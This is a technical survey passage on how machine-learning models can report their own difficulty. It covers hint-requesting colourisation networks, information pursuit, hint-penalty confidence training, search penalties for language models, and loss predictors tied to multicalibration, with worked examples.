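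The colour of the big square is as hard to guess as that of the small one, and it ranks higher only because there is more of it. The ranking is therefore not a list of difficulty. Nobody could predict the colours in Dark Snail, so failing to guess them doesn't reveal a weakness in the network. A network can therefore learn to ask good questions in a good order without revealing anything about its own shortcomings.

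Cho and colleagues then tested the ranking on real pictures, scoring the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error, then

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

in decibels. An increase of 3 decibels means about half the squared error. The researchers moved one region to the front of the list and gave the network a hint for that region only. PSNR tended to fall as they took the hint from further down the ranking, so the highly ranked regions were indeed the more useful ones.

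This test improves on the question-order test by measuring the effect on the same model that did the ranking. However, the colouring network was trained with the most useful region in first place, so some of the decline may come from its unfamiliarity with a minor region there. The test also measures only how much a hint helps, not how wrong the network was about the region beforehand.

Cho and colleagues also compared GuidingPainter with the point-based network that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues published in 2017, using their count of required hints. The 2017 network received its hints at random positions.

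| Pictures | PSNR to reach | Random points | GuidingPainter's regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Yumi's Cells*, a web comic | 20.5 | 13.82 | 11.08 |
| Anime illustrations | 17.5 | 14.79 | 11.39 |
| Photographs of faces | 19.5 | 11.64 | 6.98 |

A method based on scribbles scored 31.00 on all three sets. The researchers allowed 30 hints and recorded 31 for a failure, so the method apparently never reached the target.

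GuidingPainter needed 20% to 40% fewer hints than the point-based network, but some of that saving comes from the form of the hint. Each of its hints colours a whole region and shows where the region ends, while with a point the network must infer how far the colour extends. Grey photographs reveal more about the boundaries than sketches do, and when Cho and colleagues switched to them, GuidingPainter's lead in PSNR was only 0.4 to 0.7 decibels.

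Thirteen people with backgrounds in computer science and AI tried both systems. With GuidingPainter they spent less time on each hint, 7.80 seconds instead of 11.87 on the web comic and 7.13 instead of 7.82 on faces. Their total colouring time fell by 14.2% on average. GuidingPainter presents the region and the user chooses only the colour, so these results are good evidence that it is convenient, but they don't test whether the regions are difficult.

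### Hints at the worst points

If the hardest places were also the best ones to ask about, hints at points of maximum error should help more than hints at random points. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2017) compared the two in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors*. Each hint revealed the average colour of a 7 by 7 pixel patch. In one condition, a program placed the hints at random. In the other, it placed each hint where the current colouring differed most from the true picture, averaged over a 25 by 25 pixel window.

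Kang and colleagues adopted the protocol and added their asking network, which chose which regions to request. The table gives PSNR in decibels for three of the five methods they compared. The oldest, by Levin and colleagues, spreads the colours it receives across similar neighbouring pixels and uses no learned knowledge of what objects look like.

| Hints | Levin, random | Levin, worst point | Zhang, random | Zhang, worst point | Asking network, own questions |
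|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.82 | 22.97 | 24.43 | 24.43 | 24.64 |
| 1 | 24.01 | 19.22 | 25.37 | 25.58 | 28.16 |
| 2 | 24.85 | 23.68 | 26.19 | 26.94 | 29.32 |
| 3 | 25.27 | 24.94 | 26.69 | 27.76 | 29.62 |

For Levin's method, a hint at the worst point did more harm than good. It lowered PSNR from 22.97 to 19.22, which more than doubles the squared error and leaves the picture further from the truth than plain grey would be. Another older method, by Endo and colleagues, fell to 18.21 after one such hint, against 22.96 after a random one. Both methods still did worse with the chosen points than with random ones after three hints. (The two values for Levin without hints should be equal, so very small differences in those columns mean little.)

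A likely reason is that these methods start from a grey picture. The point of maximum error is then the one with the most vivid colour, perhaps a red balloon, and a method that can only spread colours paints much of the sky red. In the formula, the balloon has a high variance and almost no covariance with the rest of the picture, but the method treats the covariance as high.

Zhang's network has learned where a colour belongs, and it did benefit from hints at the points where its error was largest. The advantage over hints at random points was only 0.21 decibels with one hint and reached 1.07 with three. These gains are small given that the program choosing the points could look up the true errors, which no network can do in use.

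The asking network's first question raised its PSNR by 3.52 decibels, cutting the squared error by more than half. The second added 1.16 decibels and the third 0.30. The gains would be expected to shrink like this if the network asks its most useful question first. Kang and colleagues attribute the strong results to the early questions covering the regions hardest to predict.

The table isn't evidence for that explanation, because the asking network received the average colour of a region, often a whole object, while the methods it was compared with received small patches. It also drew each region itself, so it could match the colour to the right pixels. These advantages would raise PSNR even if the choice of region had nothing to do with difficulty.

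In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of their network that receives facts about the whole picture rather than hints at particular points. It reached 25.78 decibels when given only the average saturation, a single number for how vivid the colours are. That is about what the point-based version reached with one hint at the worst point. With a histogram of the picture's colours, it reached 27.85, close to the asking network's 28.16 after one question. A histogram contains far more numbers than one reply, so the match is only suggestive, but much of the gain from a first question could come from learning the general colour scheme.

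Kang and colleagues never tested the asking network with random questions. A fair comparison would train a second network on replies about randomly chosen objects and check how far below 28.16 it scores after one reply. The difference would measure how much the choice of question contributes. Replacing the original network's maps with random ones after training would be unfair, because that network has learned to use replies to its own maps. Even the fair comparison would measure how useful the questions are, and connecting that to difficulty would require the network's own error maps.

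### The most informative question

Information pursuit chooses each question by its expected information gain rather than by difficulty. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) uses it to build classifiers whose questions serve as explanations. A user supplies the list of permitted questions, and the program stops asking when one class is probable enough.

The program estimates the gain with a generative model that has learned how images and classes are related. Finding the shortest series of queries is computationally intractable in general, so the program picks the best next query instead.

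On a picture of a handwritten 6, the program first queries a patch of 3 by 3 pixels near the centre, and the answer makes 1 the most probable digit. The next patch, slightly lower, contains a horizontal stroke, and the probability moves to 2, 3, 6 and 8. After two more patches, the program gives 6 a probability of over 90%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat this chain of queries and answers as the explanation of the prediction. The explanation is complete because the final probabilities depend on nothing else. An asking network's questions can't explain its colouring in the same way, since the network also receives the whole grey picture.

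The chain of queries explains the prediction, but it doesn't list what the model finds hard. The first query is the same for every image because the program picks it before processing any part of the input, so that query carries no information about a particular image. An asking network, by contrast, produces its first map after processing the grey picture.

How informative a reply is also depends on the target. In the example with the confetti and the wall, suppose all the values follow bell curves and each reply carries noise with a variance of 1. A reply then provides ½ log₂(1 + Var(a)) bits of information about the picture, which is 1.66 bits for one speck of confetti and 0.5 for the wall. A program built to gain as many bits as possible would start with the confetti, while one built to minimize squared error would start with the wall. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count only information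 about the class.

Unlike the asking network, information pursuit can stop early, so the number of questions varies with the input. A long chain of questions could serve as a report of difficulty. At a threshold of 99% confidence, the program needed an average of 5.2 patches for handwritten digits, 12.9 for Japanese characters and 14.5 for pictures of clothing. The best published classifiers also do progressively worse on these datasets, in the same order.

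However, the count depends on the queries. For the digits it was 21.1 with single pixels and 4.6 with patches of 4 by 4. Sorting news headlines by topic took 199.3 queries on average, because each query was about one word out of a thousand and almost every answer was no. Counts are comparable only within one list of queries, and even then it would be necessary to check that the images with long chains are the ones the model gets wrong.

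Another problem is that the threshold relies on the model's own probabilities. On the pictures of clothing, the classifier was right 85.60% of the time with its short chains, and 87.56% of the time with the answers to every query. It usually stopped at 99% confidence after about 15 of several hundred patches, so with accuracy that low it can't be well calibrated. Many of its short chains must have ended in a confident mistake, and those images would have been labeled easy because they took few queries.

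## Making the model pay for hints

An asking network receives no penalty for asking, so it keeps asking even when only easy regions are left. If each reply added a penalty to the loss, asking would lower the total loss only where the reply reduced the rest of the loss by more than the penalty. DeVries and Taylor (2018) trained image classifiers this way in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*. They compare the network to a student who may ask for hints during a test but loses a few marks for each one. Her best strategy is to answer the questions she is sure of and take hints on the rest. The number of hints she takes on each question then shows roughly how confident she was, although nobody told her how confident to be.

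The classifier outputs the usual class probabilities and a number c between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the true label the network receives as a hint. During training, a program mixes the network's probabilities with the true label, in proportions c and 1 − c, and computes the loss from the mixture. The network gets no hint when c = 1 and the full label when c = 0. The program adds a penalty of −λ log c to the loss, where λ sets how heavily hints are penalized. The penalty is zero at c = 1 and grows without limit as c approaches 0.

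After training, there are no labels to mix in. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that c then serves only as a confidence score.

### What c measures

DeVries and Taylor don't derive the best value of c, but it follows from their loss. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the true class. The mixture gives that class cp + (1 − c), which equals 1 − c(1 − p), so the loss is

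L(c) = −log(1 − c(1 − p)) − λ log c

A larger c raises the first term and lowers the second. The two effects balance when

(1 − p) / (1 − c(1 − p)) = λ / c

and solving for c gives

c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p))

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the result at three prices.

| p | c at λ = 0.01 | c at λ = 0.1 | c at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1 |
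| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

For any fixed penalty weight λ, c never falls as p rises, so it can rank inputs by difficulty. But c isn't the probability of being right, and its value depends on λ. When λ = 0.1, c reaches 1 at p = 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.91. Below that point, the network mixes in just enough of the label to raise the true class's probability to 0.91. The lowest value of c, at p = 0, is λ/(1 + λ), or about 0.09.

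The formula is slightly too optimistic, because the network has to set c without knowing which class is true. If the network gives one of two classes 90% and is right nine times in ten, the formula gives a c of 0.91 when the likelier class is true and 0.10 when the other one is, but the network must use the same c in both cases. The value with the lowest expected loss is about 0.42. It is this low because the rare errors add so much loss.

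For an evenly balanced input, p is 1/2 whichever class is true, and c is 0.18. Like the loss on the car and the ladybird, c is the same whether the doubt comes from ambiguity or weakness.

### How the training fails

The basic method often stopped working partway through training, as c drifted to 1 for every picture. Judging by the formula, this probably happened because once the classifier gives the true class more than 91% on nearly all its training pictures, hints at λ = 0.1 add more penalty than they remove from the classification loss. DeVries and Taylor therefore adjust λ during training. They set a budget β for the average penalty, and after each training step the program raises λ if the penalty is above β and lowers it if the penalty is below.

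This keeps the network taking hints, but it makes the level of c a poor measure of accuracy, because the budget largely determines that level. With a budget of 0.3, if a network gives the true class a probability of 95% on every picture, the weight on the hint penalty settles near 0.04 and c near 0.74. If the network gives the true class only 50% on every picture, the weight settles near 0.59, but c still settles near 0.74.

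Hints also let the network use the supplied labels instead of learning difficult class boundaries. With p = 0.1 and no hint, the loss falls at a rate of 1/p = 10 as p rises. With the best c at λ = 0.1, the rate is only 0.11, about ninety times smaller, so the network learns almost nothing from a picture when it uses a hint. DeVries and Taylor therefore gave hints on only half of each batch of training pictures, so that the other half would still train the network to classify hard pictures.

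Large networks had a different problem on small datasets. They learned to classify every training picture correctly, so they had no errors left from which to learn when confidence should be low. They then began to give low confidence to pictures that should have been easy. The budget may make this worse, because λ keeps falling until the networks take hints on some pictures. DeVries and Taylor made the training pictures harder by cropping and flipping them and masking out random patches.

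The penalty for hints, the budget, the share of pictures with hints and the amount of masking can each change c even if the input is no harder or easier to predict. DeVries and Taylor chose β = 0.3 so that the best threshold for a flag would fall near 0.5, which they thought users would find intuitive. They also found that budgets between 0.1 and 1.0 made little difference to how well c detected unfamiliar pictures. That makes sense if the budget mainly stretches the scale of c without changing how it ranks inputs. A user can therefore trust the ranking more than the exact value of c.

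### Noisy points and unfamiliar pictures

DeVries and Taylor first tried the method on 500 points in a plane, arranged in an XOR pattern, where each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. They added increasing amounts of noise, which made the classes overlap along their boundaries. Confidence was low in the overlapping regions, where a point's class was ambiguous, and high where only one class appeared.

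They also noticed that, with a fixed budget, the lowest confidence on the map rose with the noise. This follows from the formula, because more noise means more hints. The penalty then exceeds the budget, so λ increases and raises the confidence floor, λ/(1 + λ). The same overlap can therefore receive higher confidence in a noisier dataset.

The main experiments tested whether c is lower for pictures unlike anything in training. DeVries and Taylor trained classifiers on either house numbers (the SVHN dataset) or ten kinds of object such as dogs and ships (CIFAR-10), then mixed the test pictures with scenes and objects from other collections. For comparison, they trained classifiers without the second output and used the highest class probability as the confidence score. The table gives the classification error of both kinds of network and the share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted as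 familiar when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Network and training pictures | Passed, class probability | Passed, c | Error without c | Error with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, house numbers | 12.2 | 4.2 | 2.89 | 2.77 |
| WideResNet, house numbers | 15.7 | 5.3 | 2.77 | 2.66 |
| VGG13, house numbers | 14.2 | 4.3 | 3.05 | 2.98 |
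| DenseNet, objects | 40.9 | 28.9 | 4.17 | 4.39 |
| WideResNet, objects | 36.1 | 23.3 | 3.25 | 3.46 |
| VGG13, objects | 41.6 | 19.2 | 5.28 | 5.44 |

The learned confidence did better in every row and barely changed accuracy. Classification error fell by about 0.1 points on house numbers and rose by about 0.2 on objects.

c didn't always do better than other methods. With VGG13 trained on objects, random noise passed as familiar under c 65.7% of the time for one kind of noise and 84.1% for the other, compared with 20.7% and 31.1% under plain class probability. ODIN, an earlier detector that shifts each picture slightly towards its predicted class before scoring it, beat a similarly adapted version of c with DenseNet trained on objects, but did worse in the other five cases.

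These results are weak evidence that the network can predict its errors on its own task. A photograph of a bedroom fits none of the classes, such as dogs and ships, so the test measures unfamiliarity, much like Elton's warning light. DeVries and Taylor came closer to testing for errors when they set a threshold that best separated right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10, then used it to detect unfamiliar pictures. The detector's average error rate rose only modestly, from 9.1–10.9% to 10.6–12.7%. So c must be fairly low on both mistakes and strange inputs, which is convenient for a user but makes a low value harder to interpret. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) later benchmarked the method against plain class probabilities.

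### A hint for every word

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation*, applied the same loss to translation. A translation network produces one word at a time, giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary at each step. Their version also outputs a confidence value c for each word. During training, the program mixes the reference translation's word into the prediction in proportion 1 − c and adds a penalty of −λ log c to the loss.

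Hints given early in training badly damaged the translations, so Lu and colleagues started with a very high penalty, λ = 30, and let it decay. At that penalty, c can't usefully go below 0.97, which effectively means no hints. By the end of the longest training runs, λ was near 1.1, where hints become worthwhile for words with a probability under about 0.48. They gave hints on half of each batch, as DeVries and Taylor had done. They also computed c from the lower layers of the network, because using the top layer for both c and translation made the translations worse. With these precautions, the extra output left translation quality unchanged.

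The confidence values were tested on translations that professional translators had rated from 0 to 100. A sentence's average c correlated with the ratings at 0.557 for Estonian to English and 0.569 for Romanian to English, while the plain translation probability correlated at 0.514 and 0.529. Both measures did worse from English into German and Chinese, where the correlations were 0.218 and 0.293 for c and 0.179 and 0.258 for the probability. A strong model trained on human ratings did better on all four pairs, with correlations between 0.273 and 0.763.

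A test on single words is more informative. Two graduate students marked each word in 250 Chinese-to-English translations as acceptable or bad. The AUROC for finding the bad words was 0.859 with c and 0.726 with the highest word probability. A method that runs the network many times with random parts switched off scored 0.865 but needed much more computation.

Unlike the tests on unfamiliar pictures, this one measures the network's own errors. It may also filter out some ambiguity. Most sentences have several good translations, so a word can differ from the reference without being wrong. In an earlier annotation of the same kind, Lu and colleagues counted only definite mistakes as bad. If the students did the same, a network that flagged every word with a good synonym would have scored poorly. The sample is small and covers one pair of languages, but it is some of the better evidence that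 penalizing hints can expose real errors.

Lu and colleagues trained a network on news and gave it documents about COVID-19. The words with the lowest confidence included "syndrome" and the fragment "patho", while punctuation and prepositions had the highest. Ranking by word probability showed no such pattern. Medical terms usually have a settled translation, and the network was unsure of them because they are rare in news, so more data looks likely to remove this uncertainty. c separated whole medical sentences from news sentences with an AUROC of 0.721, against 0.641 for probability. For translations of the Quran, though, probability was slightly better, at 0.905 against 0.895.

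Lu and colleagues also used confidence to improve the translations themselves. Networks often learn better if training doesn't demand complete certainty. In standard label smoothing, the target gives the reference word 90% and spreads the other 10% over the rest of the vocabulary. Their version varies that share by word:

ε = 0.1 · exp(1 − c/ĉ)

where ĉ is the average confidence in the batch. A word of average confidence gets the usual 10%, and a word with half that confidence gets 16.5%. On BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations, this beat standard smoothing by 0.72 points from Chinese to English, 0.35 from English to German, 0.50 from German to English and 0.79 from Romanian to English. These gains improve the translations without making the network more transparent.

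### Charging language models for help

In newer work on language models, the help is usually a search or an answer from a stronger model, and it remains available after training. The models are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program samples several attempts at a question and reinforces the ones that score best. Using help lowers an attempt's score. In *MMSearch-R1* (2025), for example, a correct answer scores lower if the model searched for it.

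Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *MASH*, used such a penalty to make a model report which questions it finds difficult. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer factual questions with a penalty for searching. They then removed the search tool and counted every attempted search as "I don't know". They prove that the best policy answers without help exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the highest reward it could expect with help. The penalty therefore sets the threshold for flagging a question, as c did.

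With a mild penalty, the model still searched 99.8% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of questions that need at most one search. Gul and colleagues then tried a strict rule, under which an attempt that used search earned nothing if another attempt at the same question succeeded without it. Under this rule, the model answered 36% of the questions without searching, but overall accuracy fell from 59.8% to 56.4%. With the search tool removed, it flagged 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and 19% of those the original model always got right.

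These flags mostly mark weaknesses in the model, because a question such as "Who was the first US president?" has one answer, which a better-trained model would know. That is a property of the task, though, and the reward would also favour searching on an ambiguous question if searching helped.

The problem of free labels returned when Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the correct answer. Within 50 steps of every training run, the model had settled on always asking, even under the strict penalty. Always asking is easy to discover and earns a reward on every question the model can't yet answer. DeVries and Taylor's network also received true labels, but it could adjust c gradually, whereas a model that either searches or doesn't has to find the right mix by trial and error. Gul and colleagues conclude that selective asking depended on their search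 engine being imperfect.

Giving a model help without a penalty can improve its answers while making its report of what it finds hard worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered abstention accuracy by 12.8%. Hints without a penalty can also serve only to train the model. *QuestA* (2025) added partial solutions to mathematics problems during training, which raised the average test score without hints from 60.44 to 63.26, but the model never had to indicate which problems it found hard.

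*Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026) taught a small model when to consult a larger one without relying on a penalty for asking. The small model attempted each training problem 16 times alone. Problems it solved 12 times or fewer were labelled as needing advice, and it was rewarded for asking on those problems and no others. A separate model learned to write short questions that kept the larger model's reply within a budget. Before training, the correlation between a problem's difficulty and the rate of asking was −0.32, so the model asked more on easy problems. After training, it was 0.75. *RelayLLM* (2026) similarly adjusts its reward according to whether a question is solvable alone, solvable with the larger model's help, or out of reach.

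Such training seems necessary, because language models respond poorly to a penalty stated only in the instructions. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice questions and let them consult an expert for a fee in points. A correct answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert. At the highest fee, even a correct expert answer left the model with −0.5 points or less, while a wrong answer of its own lost no points. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 consulted the expert more than half the time at that fee.

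All seven models asked more often when their measured confidence was lower, so the requests carried some information. But the expert's stated accuracy hardly affected how often they asked. With no fee, raising it from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6. Fine-tuning on the costs then recovered 59% to 87% of the points lost through bad decisions, though it also made the models less consistent between offers that differed in accuracy and fee but had the same expected score.

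You et al. also tested a simple program that chose between the model's answer and the expert's by comparing the model's confidence with the expert's expected score. This gained 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over letting the model choose. But the program did just as well when it used the model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question, so knowing which questions the model found hard didn't help in that experiment.

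## Predicting one's own loss

With DeVries and Taylor's classifier, the reported confidence depends partly on the penalty for hints. A more direct method adds a second output to the network and trains it to estimate the loss of the main output, which gives the answer. Researchers call these outputs heads because each is a small set of layers on top of a shared network. The second head is a loss predictor, a function that estimates a given model's loss on a given input. During training, its target is the main head's actual loss, computed from the true answer. After training, it estimates the loss from the input alone.

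### Ranking pairs of examples

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, built such a network to choose new training data. Unlabelled pictures are cheap but labels cost money, so a developer wants to pay for only the most useful labels. Yoo and Kweon first train both heads on 1,000 randomly chosen labelled pictures. The second head then estimates the loss on unlabelled pictures, people label the 1,000 with the highest estimates, and the cycle repeats.

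The second head reads features from several layers of the main network, compresses each set to 128 numbers, and combines them into one estimate. Yoo and Kweon first trained it to minimize the squared difference between the estimated and actual loss, but this worked badly because the main head's losses shrink as it learns. The second head mostly followed the falling average without learning which pictures were harder.

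They therefore trained it on pairs. If picture i has a higher loss than picture j, and the second head's estimates are sᵢ and sⱼ, the second head's own loss is

max(0, 1 − (sᵢ − sⱼ))

For example, suppose the actual losses are 2.0 and 0.5 and the estimates are 0.9 and 0.6. The order is right, but the estimates differ by only 0.3, so the second head incurs a loss of 0.7. Training pushes the estimates apart until they differ by 1. If the actual losses later fall to 0.2 and 0.05, the target stays the same, because only their order matters. As a result, the estimates have no fixed scale. A developer can use them to rank pictures, but needs held-out data to convert them into expected losses.

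The table shows percentage scores on three tasks after the last cycle. Entropy selection picks the pictures on which the main head's probabilities are most evenly spread, and core-set selection picks pictures that differ from one another.

| Task | Random | Entropy | Core-set | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying objects (CIFAR-10) | 87.64 | 90.59 | 90.10 | 91.01 |
| Detecting objects | 71.17 | 72.22 | 71.71 | 73.38 |
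| Locating body parts | 78.62 | 78.99 | 79.85 | 80.46 |

Selecting pictures by predicted loss gave the best results on all three. The network learned more from the labels of these pictures than from the labels of random ones, so the selected pictures can't have been merely ambiguous.

But the advantage over entropy was only 0.42 points in classification, compared with more than a point on the other tasks, even though the second head ranked losses best in classification. Given two test pictures, it picked the one with the higher loss about 91% of the time in classification, 70% in detection and 75% in locating body parts. For body parts, its estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual losses, compared with 0.45 for entropy. The body-part network doesn't output probabilities, so Yoo and Kweon constructed an entropy from its location maps.

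The two heads can also interfere with each other. *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, a 2024 paper on loss heads for image models, reports a conflict between classifying and estimating the loss. *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* (2025) describes a remedy in which the second head, again trained by ranking pairs, learns from the shared features without changing them. Late in training, Yoo and Kweon had similarly stopped the second head from adjusting the main network.

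Special methods for estimating difficulty added little in classification, even on a much larger dataset. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared many methods on ImageNet, including heads that predict the loss or the chance of a correct answer. Most methods came within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary classifier's probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. The loss heads are not among the exceptions they name.

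### The loss implied by a probability

A classifier's probabilities already imply an expected loss. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the model's probability of "yes". If p is right, the model will be off by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. Its expected squared loss is therefore

H(p) = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Gollakota and colleagues use the model's self-entropy as the baseline for every loss predictor, since anyone can calculate it from the model's answer alone. They measure a loss predictor's advantage by how much lower its mean squared error is than that of self-entropy when predicting the actual loss.

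Suppose a model outputs 0.7 for every customer of a bank when asked whether the customer will repay a loan. In one half of the customers, group A, 90% repay. In the other half, group B, 50% do. The overall rate is 70%, so the model is calibrated. Self-entropy is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for everyone, which is also the correct average. But the expected losses in the two groups are

A: 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13

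B: 0.5 × 0.3² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.29

A loss predictor can use this difference only if it can tell the groups apart. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, the loss predictor receives only the model's prediction, which is 0.7 for every customer, so its best estimate of the loss is always 0.21. At the next level it also receives the input, such as the customer's income and payment history. At the highest it also receives a representation of the input, which can be internal (features that the model itself computed, like those passed to the second head of a two-headed network) or external (from another source, such as another network or a human expert).

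A loss predictor with prediction-only access can beat self-entropy only if the model is miscalibrated, for example if 90% of all customers with a prediction of 0.7 repay. For loss predictors with more access, the relevant standard is multicalibration, which also requires calibration within subgroups. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) illustrates the difference with a model of disease risk that is calibrated overall but wrong for patients with a particular medical history. The bank's model has the same fault, since its 0.7 is too low for group A and too high for group B.

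### Why an advantage exposes an error

The theorem of Gollakota and colleagues makes this connection general. It says that a loss predictor can beat self-entropy only if the model fails a matching test of multicalibration, and that a failure of such a test allows some loss predictor to beat self-entropy. The proof starts from an identity. If p\* is the true probability of "yes", the expected loss is

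H(p) + (p\* − p)H′(p)

where H′(p) is the slope of H at p. For squared loss, H′(p) = 1 − 2p. At p = 0.7 the slope is −0.4, so the formula gives 0.21 − 0.08 = 0.13 for group A and 0.21 + 0.08 = 0.29 for group B.

The same identity holds for other proper scores with a smooth H. For a fixed p, the expected loss is a straight line as a function of p\*. Under a proper score, reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss, so the line never drops below the curve H(p\*) and touches it at p\* = p. The line is therefore the tangent to H at p, with slope H′(p).

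For a single customer, let y be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The actual loss then exceeds self-entropy by e = (y − p)H′(p). Let δ be the amount by which the loss predictor's estimate exceeds self-entropy. Writing E for the average over inputs, the advantage is

E[e²] − E[(e − δ)²] = 2E[δe] − E[δ²]

If the advantage is positive, E[δe] must be at least half as large. Written out, that average is

E[δH′(p)(y − p)]

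The factor y − p is the error in the model's probability, and δH′(p) is a weight for each input. A multicalibrated model's errors should cancel under every weighting in the chosen class. If they don't cancel when weighted by δH′(p), the loss predictor has found inputs on which the model's probabilities are wrong in a consistent direction.

Conversely, suppose E[δH′(p)(y − p)] = β > 0, with δ always between −1 and 1. Then a loss predictor that outputs H(p) + βδ has an advantage of at least 2β² − β² = β². So if such a weighting reveals an error in p, some loss predictor can do better than H(p).

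The full statement covers a whole class F of loss predictors, with losses between 0 and 1. Let C be the set of weightings (f − H(p))H′(p) for every f in F, and let M be the largest average error under any of them, ignoring its sign. Then

½ · (best advantage in F) ≤ M ≤ √(best advantage in F′)

where F′ also contains estimates that move part of the way from self-entropy towards a member of F, or away from it. In the loan example, suppose F contains only the predictor that outputs 0.13 for group A and 0.29 for group B. Its advantage is 0.0064, and M is also 0.0064. The theorem guarantees only that M lies between 0.0032 and 0.08. That is enough to show that an error exists, but it's a rough guide to its size.

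### From the report to the repair

The identity can also be run backwards to correct the model. If the loss predictor's estimates are exact, then

p\* = p + δ/H′(p)

This gives 0.7 + (−0.08)/(−0.4) = 0.9 for group A and 0.7 + 0.08/(−0.4) = 0.5 for group B. After the correction, the expected losses are 0.09 and 0.25. Self-entropy now equals these values, so the loss predictor no longer has an advantage over it.

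The average loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17. This improvement doesn't depend on perfect estimates. Suppose the model's errors don't cancel under some weighting c between −1 and 1, so that E[c(y − p)] = α. Adding αc to the model's probabilities changes the average squared loss by −2α² + α²E[c²], which lowers it by at least α². (Moving any probability that ends up outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end lowers the loss further.) In the loan example, setting c to 1 for group A and −1 for group B gives α = 0.2. Adding 0.2 to the probabilities in group A and subtracting 0.2 in group B lowers the loss by the full 0.04.

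In classification, a loss predictor that estimates loss better than the model's own probabilities do points to an error that someone could correct, because the same information would also raise the model's accuracy. A developer could use a loss predictor to audit a model, correct the errors it finds, and then remove the predictor. If the predictor keeps a clear advantage while the model is in use, the main head is still making errors that could be reduced using information available to the loss predictor.

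However, a high predicted loss doesn't show where the model is weak. The loss of 0.13 in group A consists of 0.09 from ambiguity and 0.04 from weakness, while the loss of 0.29 in group B consists of 0.25 from ambiguity and 0.04 from weakness. The weakness is the same size in both groups, but flagging high predicted losses would mark only group B. The gap between predicted loss and self-entropy reveals the weakness in both. In group A that gap is negative because the model was underconfident there, so a developer who looked only for unexpectedly high losses would miss half the error.

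If the loss predictor has no advantage, that is weak evidence that the model is good. The predictor may lack the data or capacity to separate the groups, in which case it will output 0.21 for everyone and the error will stay hidden.

A more accurate model can also be worse at estimating its own loss. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) studies predictors that do at least as well as every member of a comparison class under many different losses. It proves that they need not be calibrated, because moving each prediction closer to the truth preserves the guarantee even if it spoils calibration. For example, raising a model's prediction for group A from 0.7 to 0.8 while leaving group B at 0.7 can reduce the actual average loss from 0.21 to 0.195 but reduce average self-entropy further, to 0.185, so that the model's own probabilities now understate its loss. The paper also considers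 a stricter requirement, roughly that losses on real outcomes match losses on outcomes simulated from the model's own probabilities. It shows that meeting this requirement does take calibration, and that errors must also cancel within subgroups.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) extends the theorem to counting errors, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's own estimate of its loss is then the smaller of p and 1 − p. In the loan example, the model predicts "yes" for everyone and estimates its error rate at 30%, while the actual rates are 10% and 50%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make the same connection for selective prediction. They also find that rescaling a model's confidence rarely changes the order of its answers, whereas a method that uses features of the input can change it.

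*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses multicalibration to adjust an initial predictor of whether a language model's response is correct. The adjustments are made within groups defined by the topic or by the model's written reasoning. Groups based on the reasoning help only if they carry information that the initial predictor missed, as the theorem would suggest.

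### Tests on bank customers

Gollakota and colleagues tested the link between advantage and multicalibration on two public datasets. Credit Default records which credit-card customers failed to pay, and Bank Marketing records how customers responded to a bank's sales campaign. The researchers defined 13 subgroups of customers in Credit Default and 15 in Bank Marketing.

They trained six kinds of model to predict the outcomes: decision trees, support vector machines, naive Bayes, logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks. They then trained four kinds of loss predictor for each model and measured each predictor's advantage over self-entropy. To measure multicalibration, they computed a smoothed calibration error (smECE) within each subgroup and took the largest value. The smoothing avoids sorting the predictions into bins.

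Loss predictors had a larger advantage on models with larger calibration errors in their worst subgroup. This held across models and kinds of loss predictor. Gollakota and colleagues then compared subgroups using one kind of loss predictor, a small neural network. For decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes, which were poorly calibrated overall, the advantage was larger in the worse-calibrated subgroups. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible in every subgroup.

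The pattern matches the theorem, but the results appear in plots without a table of advantages, so the direction of the effect is easier to judge than its size. Both datasets also consist of short customer records. A large image network computes thousands of internal features, and a second head might use them to find errors that a loss predictor for customer records could not.

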